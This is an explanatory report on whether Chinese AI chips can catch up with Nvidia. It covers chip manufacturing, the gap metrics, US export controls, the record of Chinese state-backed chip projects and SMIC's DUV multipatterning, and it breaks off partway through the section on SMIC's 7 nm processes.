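# Can Chinese AI chips catch up with the frontier? The record of promises, results and forecasts

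## How AI chips are made and how the gap between them is measured

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the world market. China's government has backed a domestic chip industry for decades. Chinese companies have worked harder to replace Nvidia's products with their own since the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Huawei, which also makes telecoms equipment and phones, is the leader among these companies, and its AI chips are called Ascend.

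Observers disagree about how close Huawei has come to the frontier. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found Chinese hardware closing the gap on paper, but expected it to stay at least a generation behind. Later that year McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, concluded that Huawei was falling further back. Both Huang and McGuire had a stake in the answer, since Huang's company sells chips and McGuire, a former US official, argues for keeping export controls. But they were also measuring different things, which are easier to tell apart with some knowledge of how chips are made.

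### From design to data centre

Nvidia and Huawei design their AI chips and hire companies called foundries to manufacture them. A foundry prints the circuits onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan, and Huawei uses SMIC, the most advanced foundry in mainland China.

The printing step is lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, chemicals or plasma carve the pattern into the material below, and the foundry repeats this for dozens of layers. A standard formula gives the finest detail that one exposure can print:

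finest detail ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k stands for everything else about the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33. With k at 0.3, the smallest details DUV can print are about 43 nanometres wide, compared with about 12 for EUV. A foundry without EUV can still make finer features by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several interlocking exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China.

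Foundries sell their processes by "node", such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. These names once described a physical dimension on the chip but no longer do, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. The research group Epoch AI, in its 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, describes SMIC's best mass-production process as a 7 nm node in one place and as "5–7 nm" class in another. But the process has a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

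Some dies come out faulty. The share that work is the yield, and it depends heavily on size. If defects land at random across a wafer, the chance that a die escapes all of them falls exponentially with its area:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of dies the size of a phone chip (137 square millimetres) are good. At the same defect density, only 12% of dies would be good at 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size a lithography machine can expose at once. The actual loss is smaller because designers include spare circuits and switch off the broken ones, but larger dies still have lower yields. A foundry with a less mature process therefore has good reason to make smaller dies and join more of them together.

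The next component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply Nvidia. China's main producer, CXMT, has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries data between them over thousands of short paths. This report calls the finished package a chip. Packaging has its own yield, and one bad joint can waste several good dies and their memory.

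| Step | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, and the smaller XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | Chinese packaging companies |
| Links between chips | NVLink | UnifiedBus |
| Software | CUDA | CANN |

The right-hand column shows the supply chain Huawei is moving towards, but Huawei's products have not always come from it. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A "Chinese chip" can therefore be a Chinese design that contains foreign silicon.

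A large model needs many chips, so the last hardware step is linking them. If the links are slow, chips sit idle waiting for data. Nvidia connects a fairly small group, 72 chips in its current racks, so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds and soon thousands of them, but the speed of data exchange in its network depends more on how far apart the chips are.

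Software determines how much of this hardware's capacity goes into useful work. Nvidia's CUDA, which lets programmers use its chips without managing every circuit, has been maturing since 2007. Huawei released its counterpart, CANN, more than a decade later, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers find it unstable and poorly documented. Software can make a large difference even on identical hardware. In measurements cited by Epoch AI, the research firm SemiAnalysis ran the same Nvidia rack with two different programs for serving a model. One produced 1,920 tokens (word fragments) per second per chip and the other 9,228. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic capacity that goes into useful work on a real model, and specification sheets don't show it.

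### Arithmetic, memory and number formats

Specification sheets lead with arithmetic speed, in teraflops (TFLOPS, trillions of operations per second) or petaflops (PFLOPS, a thousand times more). The figure means little without the number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, which allow 65,536, 256 and 16 distinct patterns respectively. Halving the bits halves the data to move and roughly doubles the speed on a chip built for the shorter format. It also increases rounding error, which is usually less of a problem when running a finished model than when training one.

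Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip commonly used for comparison, reaches 989 TFLOPS in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. Comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's FP16 speed can make the first look four times faster because of the format alone. Careful comparisons also use "dense" speeds. Nvidia advertises "sparse" speeds as well, which are twice as high but apply only when half of a model's numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern.

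Depending on the task, a chip's speed may be limited by its arithmetic or by its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic. Suppose a hypothetical chip with 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8 and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth runs a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In FP8 the model takes up 100 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, the chip reads all the parameters once, which takes 25 milliseconds, and performs about two operations on each, which takes 0.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would nearly double the number of tokens generated per second, while faster arithmetic units would make almost no difference.

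When the same chip reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it can process them all together. One 25-millisecond pass through memory then serves 200 milliseconds of arithmetic, so arithmetic becomes the limit. Engineers call this reading stage prefill and the writing stage decode. Training resembles prefill because it pushes large batches of text through the model at once, but it also adds heavy traffic between chips. Inference, which means running a finished model, includes both stages. An operator can ease the memory limit in decode by serving many users in one pass (about 125 would balance memory and arithmetic time on the invented chip), but the chip must still read each conversation's store of intermediate results, the KV cache, separately. A chip with modest arithmetic and good memory can therefore be a decent choice for chatbots even if it is a poor one for training.

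### Three gaps that can move in different directions

Performance per chip is the simplest comparison: one company's best chip divided by another's, in the same number format.

Total output is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number made. To add up different models, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS, so the invented chip above counts as about 0.5, and a million of them as about 500,000 H100-equivalents. For a chip without FP8, it divides the FP16 speed by the H100's 989 TFLOPS. McGuire calls aggregate computing power the best single measure of a country's AI hardware production. It is the right measure of how much AI a country could train or run on its own chips, but it is theoretical, because the conversion ignores memory, software and the links between chips. A chip with half the H100's arithmetic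 speed and the same memory bandwidth counts as 0.5, though it might match the H100 at decode.

Years of lag measures how long ago the leader first shipped a chip as good as the follower's current one. A four-year lag doesn't mean the follower will catch up in four years, because the leader's chips keep improving.

In an example with two invented companies, the leader shipped a chip rated at 1 H100-equivalent in year 1 and one rated at 2 in year 4, and has improved its chips faster since then.

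| | Year 5 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's best chip (H100-equivalents) | 4 | 12 |
| Follower's best chip (H100-equivalents) | 1 | 2 |
| Leader's chips made | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Follower's chips made | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Gap per chip** | **4×** | **6×** |
| **Gap in total output** | **40×** | **12×** |
| **Years of lag** | **4** | **3** |

In two years the follower has closed most of the gap in output, measured as a ratio, and cut its time lag by a year, but its chips have become worse relative to the leader's. Its absolute shortfall has also grown, from 3.9 million H100-equivalents a year to 22 million. The follower is therefore catching up by some measures in the table and falling behind by others. Something similar may happen with the real companies. Counting only Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output ratio to improve between 2026 and 2028 even as Nvidia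 extends its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory.

The choice of number format can also affect the measured gap. Blablová and Rahman found that the per-chip gap was shrinking when they compared 16-bit speeds. Nvidia has since put much of its effort into 4-bit arithmetic, where its lead is larger.

Many claims about these gaps are forecasts, and those that give a probability can be scored once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave a breakthrough a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so scores from different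 sources are directly comparable only if they use the same formula.

### The export controls

American export rules affect nearly every step in the supply chain. Most come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. The rules also apply to foreign companies, because the United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology.

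This affected Huawei first. In May 2020 BIS required a licence for chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs using American equipment. TSMC, which had produced Huawei's most advanced processors, stopped taking new orders from the company and ended shipments that September. SMIC has since become Huawei's main chip manufacturer.

In October 2022 BIS widened the controls from one company to the whole country. It barred sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and restricted sales of the equipment China would need to make its own advanced chips. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market, first the A800 (a cut-down A100), then the H800 and, after BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023, the H20. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, which Chinese firms had been stockpiling.

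Policy on finished chips then shifted repeatedly. The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and reversed course three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 it went further, announcing that it would approve sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire noted that, oddly, the H200 contains a type of memory that American rules ban from export to China when sold on its own.

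A January 2026 rule implemented the H200 decision by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, also had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff. The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on figures from a congressional committee. But a Commerce official testified in July that "very few" had shipped, and Beijing has imposed its own import limits. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but its interim chief executive then said shipments had stopped, without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

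The newest rule covers remote access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still rent one in a foreign data centre.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to bring such remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

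The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format it uses. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

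The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries. The rule also tightens foundries' checks on chip designers and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

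In early December 2026, a Chinese company can lawfully buy an H200 if the US government licenses the sale and the Chinese government allows the import, though Nvidia has stopped shipping them. High-bandwidth memory sold separately and the most advanced chipmaking equipment remain under export controls. Congress may tighten the equipment controls. The MATCH Act, still a bill on 4 December, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move in July to add three China-focused export-control measures to the annual defence bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" ahead of a summit on 2 December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*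 (2026) from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

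## What became of earlier state-backed chip projects

China made its first state plan for semiconductors in 1956, long before the United States restricted chip sales to it. By 1985 state factories had spent 1.3 billion yuan on 24 secondhand foreign production lines, but only one factory, in Wuxi, had met its production targets, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019). An American researcher who visited a Shanghai plant in the mid-1980s found it making chips 10 to 15 years out of date, with yields as low as 20 to 40%. Officials decided to concentrate their money on a few firms, and two large projects followed in the 1990s.

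### Projects 908 and 909

Project 908 gave Huajing, which ran the Wuxi factory, 2 billion yuan to become a leading chipmaker. The American company Lucent supplied the manufacturing process and a library of ready-made design elements. The project took eight years to go from idea to production, and by then its chips lagged well behind the market. Huajing's engineers also didn't know what products to make, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China is still paying the price for squandering its chance*.

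China's cabinet approved Project 909 in March 1996. The president of Hua Hong, the company in charge, told Semiconductor Digest that the plant would be "world-class". Hua Hong's Japanese partner, NEC, copied the layout of one of its own factories and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. The plant started making memory chips on schedule, but VerWey notes that relying on NEC in this way limited what Chinese engineers learned. When the world memory market slumped, the venture lost 700 million yuan in 2002. Hua Hong then changed its partner and its business model, and it survives as a foundry for older types of chip.

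### Hanxin and Loongson

In February 2003 Chen Jin, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, unveiled Hanxin 1, a processor for sound and other signals. The Shanghai government hosted the launch. A panel of senior scientists certified the chip as internationally advanced, and Chen's company claimed to have orders for more than a million.

Cong Cao's 2008 study of scientific misconduct, *從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗*, reconstructed what had happened from Chinese press investigations. Chen had obtained ten Motorola chips through his brother in the United States. He got labourers to sand off the Motorola name and a packaging company to print "Hanxin" in its place. He also collected false certificates stating that Chinese organisations had designed, manufactured, packaged and tested the chip. Over the next three years he won more than 40 research grants worth over 100 million yuan.

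Insiders complained to more than 40 government bodies without result. In December 2005 a former colleague wrote to the government again, according to China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006), and the accusations appeared on the internet the following month. The university called them fabricated and threatened legal action. In May 2006, after a government investigation, it announced that the chips were fake and dismissed Chen, Xinhua's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006) reported. None of the four Hanxin models met its claimed specifications. IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher fakes chip* adds that the first could not play MP3 files and the fourth relied on another company's processor core. When Cong Cao wrote about the case two years later, no one had prosecuted Chen. Cao argued that a few simple checks would have exposed the fraud at the start: testing the chip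 against existing products, asking which factory made it, and asking what the million chips were for.

Loongson, another processor project of the period, was genuine. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences began work in 2001 and had its first chip a year later. For most of its history Loongson used MIPS, an American instruction set (the basic commands through which software controls a processor), but in 2021 it switched to its own. The company's 3A6000 desktop processor, released in 2023, performed about as well as a low-end Intel chip from 2020. Most commercial software has to be converted to run on Loongson processors, so the company has depended on government and state-linked buyers. It lost money in 2023 and 2024.

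### The Big Fund and Tsinghua Unigroup

In 2014 the government changed its approach and set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to buy shares in chip companies. Its first round raised 138.7 billion yuan (about $20 billion), of which 67% went to manufacturing and 17% to design, according to TechNode's *China's semiconductor Big Fund executive Ding Wenwu reportedly under investigation* (2022). The recipients included SMIC, the flash-memory maker YMTC and the phone-chip designer Unisoc. Provinces and cities set up their own funds, which were larger in total. State-led investment since 2014 had passed $150 billion by 2024, according to *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff report for a US congressional commission.

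In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began confirming investigations into people who had run the Big Fund. Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China's Scandal-Struck Chip Industry 'Big Fund'* (2022) reported that by August at least six people were under investigation, including the fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and Lu Jun, the former head of the firm that managed its money. The Communist Party later expelled Lu for bribery and embezzlement, according to Ann Cao of the South China Morning Post. These cases are evidence about how officials handled public money, but they are a poor guide to which investments worked, since the same fund had backed SMIC and YMTC.

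Tsinghua Unigroup, which owned both Unisoc and YMTC, entered bankruptcy restructuring in 2021. Under its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, the group had set out to build a national champion by buying companies. It paid 16.2 billion yuan for the two firms that became Unisoc and €2.27 billion for Linxens, a French maker of chip connectors. Its assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, according to *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025). But it had used short-term debt to finance investments that were slow to produce returns. After Tsinghua University began to withdraw its backing in 2018, Unigroup could no longer sell new bonds. It defaulted in November 2020, and new owners took over in July 2022 after the restructuring.

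Zhao was arrested days after the handover, in the crackdown centred on the Big Fund, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). The court found that he had helped an associate's companies take state property worth 470 million yuan and had cost the state another 890 million by steering business to associates. Those sums were less than 0.5% of the group's assets at their peak, so debt explains the collapse much better than theft does. Unisoc and YMTC kept operating.

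### The Wuhan foundry

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), a company with no track record in the industry, promised to overtake SMIC, whose most advanced product was still a 14 nm chip in early 2021. HSMC registered in November 2017 and planned to spend 128 billion yuan on a foundry for 14 nm and 7 nm chips. A Wuhan district government was a partner. The private founders had promised only 1.8 billion yuan for a 90% stake, according to KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*, which drew on company documents and interviews with former staff.

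HSMC gained credibility by hiring Chiang Shang-yi, a former senior executive at TSMC, and by buying a DUV lithography machine from ASML. The Wuhan government said it was the only machine in mainland China that could make 7 nm chips, but an industry source told Caixin that SMIC had about ten such machines (*Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ*, 2021).

Construction had already stopped by then. In late 2019 a court suspended HSMC's right to use its building land over a dispute with a contractor. In January 2020 the company mortgaged the ASML machine for 580 million yuan, and ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* quotes loan records that describe it as "brand new. Not yet used." That summer the local government disclosed in a report that 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion yuan had never arrived. In November 2020 the district took full control of HSMC, which never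 produced a chip, and the following February it told the staff to resign.

### The projects that worked

SMIC began volume production in 2002, the year of Hua Hong's large loss. Its founder came from Taiwan's chip industry, and it recruited experienced engineers from the United States, Taiwan and Singapore. The government helped with tax holidays and loans from state banks. By early 2024 SMIC was the world's third-largest foundry, with 6% of global revenue, according to figures cited by Blaugher and colleagues.

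Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, was founded in 2004, and by 2020 its phone processors were as advanced as almost any on the market. TSMC made its Kirin 9000 on the same 5 nm generation that Apple used that year. HiSilicon had a guaranteed customer in Huawei's phone business, which made it less of a state project than the others here. But it had no factory, so when TSMC stopped making its chips in 2020, HiSilicon could not release new high-end Kirin chips until SMIC began making them in 2023. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists phone-chip design among the areas where American controls reversed Chinese progress.

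Memory chips have been the clearest success. In 2015 China bought all its memory chips from foreign firms. By 2022 domestic production covered about 10 to 15% of demand, according to Rhodium Group's *Assessing Made in China 2025* (2025). YMTC, which started in 2016, makes flash memory, which stores files in phones and computers. In 2022 the teardown firm TechInsights found YMTC's 232-layer flash in a drive on sale to the public, which put the company level with the world's leaders. American controls then set YMTC back, but it had prepared for them. From 2019 more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked full-time on removing American products from its supply chain, according to press reports cited by CSIS.

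CXMT, also founded in 2016, makes DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. It started from the technical documents of Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), up 613% from a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. CXMT's chief executive credited greater capacity as well as higher prices during a worldwide shortage. CXMT can't have expanded its factories sevenfold in a year, so prices must account for much of the increase. It has still become a large memory producer, which Project 909 never did.

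A third memory company from the same wave, Fujian Jinhua, fell behind. In 2018 the United States cut off its access to American equipment and charged it with stealing trade secrets from Micron. An American court acquitted Jinhua in 2024, but by then its Chinese rivals had been in production for years.

### Self-sufficiency targets and results

China's state-backed chip effort is usually judged against Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, says the plan set a goal of 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025. Rhodium Group says it contained no explicit semiconductor target. Blaugher and colleagues trace a 70% figure to a broader goal for "core basic components and key basic materials" across the economy. For chips, the plan's technical roadmap only projected the size of the industry and the market. Blaugher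 and colleagues still treat these projections as goals, but note that analysts had called the underlying assumptions highly optimistic.

China missed all three of its main targets for the chip industry. Domestic suppliers were supposed to provide half of its chips by 2020 but provided 16.6%. They were also supposed to provide half of its chipmaking equipment by 2020, but had reached only 16% in late 2024. China's share of the world chip market was supposed to exceed 14% by 2020. The nearest available measure, its share of value added, was 11% in 2022. Blaugher and colleagues expected China to get about 30% of its chips from local manufacturers by the end of 2025.

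China's share of its own chip market depends on whether foreign-owned factories are counted. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made 15.9% of the chips the country bought in 2020, by value. But foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned many of these factories, and Chinese-owned firms supplied only 5.9% of the market, according to EMSNow's *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its “Made in China 2025” Goals*. A year later the Chinese-owned share was 6.6%, according to van Gerven's *China still falls far short of homegrown IC production targets*. The 16.6% figure above probably includes foreign-owned factories too, because it is so close to 15.9%.

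A third method counts sales by the nationality of the company that sells the finished chip. The table applies all three methods to hypothetical chips that each sell for $100. In the first two rows, a Chinese company designs the chip and pays a foundry $40 to make it and a Chinese firm $10 to package it.

| Invented chip | Made in China | Made in China by Chinese-owned firms | Sold by Chinese companies |
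|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese design, made by SMIC | $40 | $40 | $100 |
| Chinese design, made by TSMC in Taiwan | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Samsung memory, made at Samsung's plant in China | $100 | $0 | $0 |

A fourth method adds up the revenue of designers, foundries and packagers. It would count the first chip as $150, because it counts the designer's payments to the other two twice. 凤凰网's *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, uses this difference in method to explain how China's chip industry could have revenue of $240 billion in 2025 but only 6% of world sales. 中财网's *中国半导体加速突围 全球份额升至27.4%* (2026), a stock-market news item, gives China 27.4% of the world market in the same year. Its sales figure is 1.73 trillion yuan, or about $240 billion, so it apparently compares revenue from every stage with a world total for finished chips.

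Prices can also move these shares. The research firm Omdia expects China's memory market to grow by 263% in 2026, according to TechNews 科技新報's *2026 年中國半導體市場規模上看 8,120 億美元，記憶體市場將暴增 262.9%* (2026). A share calculated by value in such a year partly reflects memory prices. Counting units avoids that problem but gives a cheap power-control chip the same weight as an AI processor. Chinese output rose from 109 billion chips in 2015 to 484 billion in 2025, according to Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*.

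More recent results in equipment are better. Chinese-made tools were about 35% of those installed at factories in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier (Wang 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). 凤凰网 says this beat an official target of 30%, although lithography lagged well behind the average. In a 2024 review cited by CSIS, the investment research firm Bernstein judged the roadmap more favorably than Blaugher and colleagues did. It expected China to beat the targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials.

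### What the successes had in common

SMIC, YMTC and CXMT all built their factories with foreign equipment. Until October 2022, foreign toolmakers could help Chinese customers plan advanced factories and fix production problems, and industry sources told CSIS that some also did contract research on advanced processes. The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* also cites help from expatriate engineers, foreign capital and intellectual property obtained "both legally and illicitly". HSMC had an ASML machine too, but it went unused because the company lacked the money and staff to run it.

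Paying customers also mattered. HiSilicon could sell to Huawei's phone division, while Huajing had a factory but no clear idea of what to make in it. Chinese foundries ran at full capacity and raised prices in the first half of 2026, largely because Chinese customers were buying Chinese wafers, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*. Hsiao sees this as a success in older types of chip but finds that Chinese foundries still lag at the leading edge.

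Memory makers such as CXMT also knew years in advance what their products had to do, because ordinary DRAM follows published industry standards. Those standards let a phone maker replace one supplier's part with another's without rewriting its software. Loongson, by contrast, had to attract programmers as well as build a processor, and a company competing with Nvidia faces a similar problem with CUDA.

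These conditions are easier to identify in hindsight than to use for prediction. Project 909 had foreign equipment, an experienced partner and a standard product, and still lost heavily when memory prices fell. CXMT sells the same type of product, but prices have moved in its favor, and it has had a decade of state support in which to improve.

### A base rate for forecasters

Forecasters start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened in the past, and then consider the details of the case. Eleven ventures in this section have a reasonably clear outcome. Four succeeded in making competitive products (SMIC, HiSilicon, YMTC and CXMT), five failed (Project 908, Hanxin, HSMC, Unigroup and Jinhua), and two had mixed results (Project 909 and Loongson). The success rate is 36%, or 55% if the mixed cases count as successes.

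Neither figure is reliable, because the ventures on the list were chosen for being famous. Suppose 10 out of 100 projects succeed, and journalists and historians write about 9 of the successes and 9 of the 90 failures. Their readers would see a success rate of 50%, when the true rate is 10%. A list made up only of scandals would make the success rate look too low. The rate also depends on whether subsidiaries are counted separately from their parent companies, since Unigroup failed but owned YMTC, which succeeded.

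A complete list of chip companies would probably give a much lower rate. Hutcheson reports in *China's Semiconductor industry in failure phase* that almost 11,000 closed in 2023 alone. Calculating a failure rate from that number would require knowing how many companies existed, and Hutcheson denies that the closures mean the industry is in trouble. He argues that Chinese policymakers deliberately give a market more money than it can absorb and expect few of the resulting firms to survive, so the industry can succeed even if nearly all of them fail.

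Promises with a deadline are a more useful comparison for most forecasting questions. Project 909 started production on time, and by one count, Chinese toolmakers beat the 30% equipment target. Project 908 was late, HSMC never produced anything, and China missed the three roadmap projections. That makes two successes out of seven, and seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. A starting probability of 10 to 30% seems reasonable for a company's promise to deliver a specific advanced chip by a specific date. It should be higher if the company already sells something similar in quantity, and lower if the plan needs machines the company can't buy.

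The same record is a bad reason to bet against Chinese progress in general. In 2019 VerWey predicted that China's plans would not create a commercially viable industry making advanced chips in competitive volumes. CXMT's growth now counts against that forecast, at least for memory chips. In early 2021 IC Insights predicted that factories in China would make 19.4% of the country's chips in 2025. If the later estimate of about 30% uses a comparable definition, that forecast was about 10 percentage points too low, and the supposed 70% target was about 40 points too high.

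## Making denser transistors without EUV machines

SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints Huawei's most advanced logic dies with DUV light. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-built EUV machines to make up for the lack of imports before 2030. SMIC repeats steps to print finer patterns than one exposure allows, and Huawei has begun stacking one die on top of another. Both methods have reached phones on sale, but they raise costs and create new ways for a chip to fail.

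### Printing fine lines with DUV light

Engineers describe a pattern by its pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. One DUV exposure can print a pitch as small as about 80 nanometres. The narrowest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, so SMIC has to build them up from a coarser pattern.

The simplest method is to print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, and print the rest in a second exposure. Its weakness is that the second exposure can be misaligned with the first. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 20 nanometres wide. If the second exposure lands 4 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nanometres, and wires separated by the narrower gaps are more likely to short-circuit.

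For the finest layers, foundries avoid this problem with self-aligned patterning, in which the thickness of a film sets the spacing:

1. The DUV machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nanometres.
2. The foundry coats the wafer with a thin film, which covers the tops and sides of the lines.
3. Plasma strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides.
4. The foundry removes the temporary lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, at a pitch of 40 nanometres.
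5. The foundry etches this pattern into the layer below, or repeats steps 2 to 4 on the walls to reach 20 nanometres.

One round is called double patterning, and two rounds are called quadruple patterning. The walls form closed loops, so the foundry needs extra exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a break, and those cuts have to line up with the walls.

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis teardown, found signs of both double and quadruple patterning in SMIC's newest process. The finest wires are consistent with quadruple patterning, and the next two layers, with pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres, are consistent with double patterning. TSMC's N6, a process of similar density, needs only double patterning for its lowest wires.

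A layer with three exposures takes about three times as long on the lithography machine as a layer with one. The added coating and etching steps can also introduce defects. If 40 extra steps each spoiled 0.5% of the dies, 82% would survive all of them. An EUV machine could in principle print lines at a 32.5-nanometre pitch in a single exposure.

### SMIC's 7 nm generations

SMIC publishes little about its advanced processes, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories that buy products and cut them open. In 2022 TechInsights found the first SMIC 7 nm die in a Bitcoin-mining machine. *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* called it the most advanced SMIC product TechInsights had seen, but suggested it might be a step towards a "true" 7 nm process with smaller logic and memory cells. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that two key pitches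 in SMIC's process matched those of TSMC's 10 nm process and that a third was looser. TechInsights then compared the process more closely with TSMC's 7 nm version and kept the 7 nm label in *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*.

A phone's main chip combines processors, graphics, memory and a modem, so it is a much harder test than a mining chip, which repeats one simple circuit many times. In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, and a TechInsights teardown found that SMIC had made the phone's Kirin 9000s chip on a 7 nm process, according to TechCentral's *Teardown of Huawei Mate60 Pro shows China’s chip breakthrough* (2023). The process, N+2, was SMIC's second 7 nm generation. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes it as the most advanced process without EUV that the firm had found in commercial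 use at a Chinese foundry. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* mentions claims that N+2 closely copies TSMC's N7.

Press reports then pointed to 5 nm production at SMIC in 2024. Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop seemed to support these reports because it contained a 5 nm processor, the Kirin 9006C. But TechInsights found that TSMC had made the processor in 2020, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*. The Kirin 9010 and 9020, the phone chips that followed the 9000s, also used N+2.

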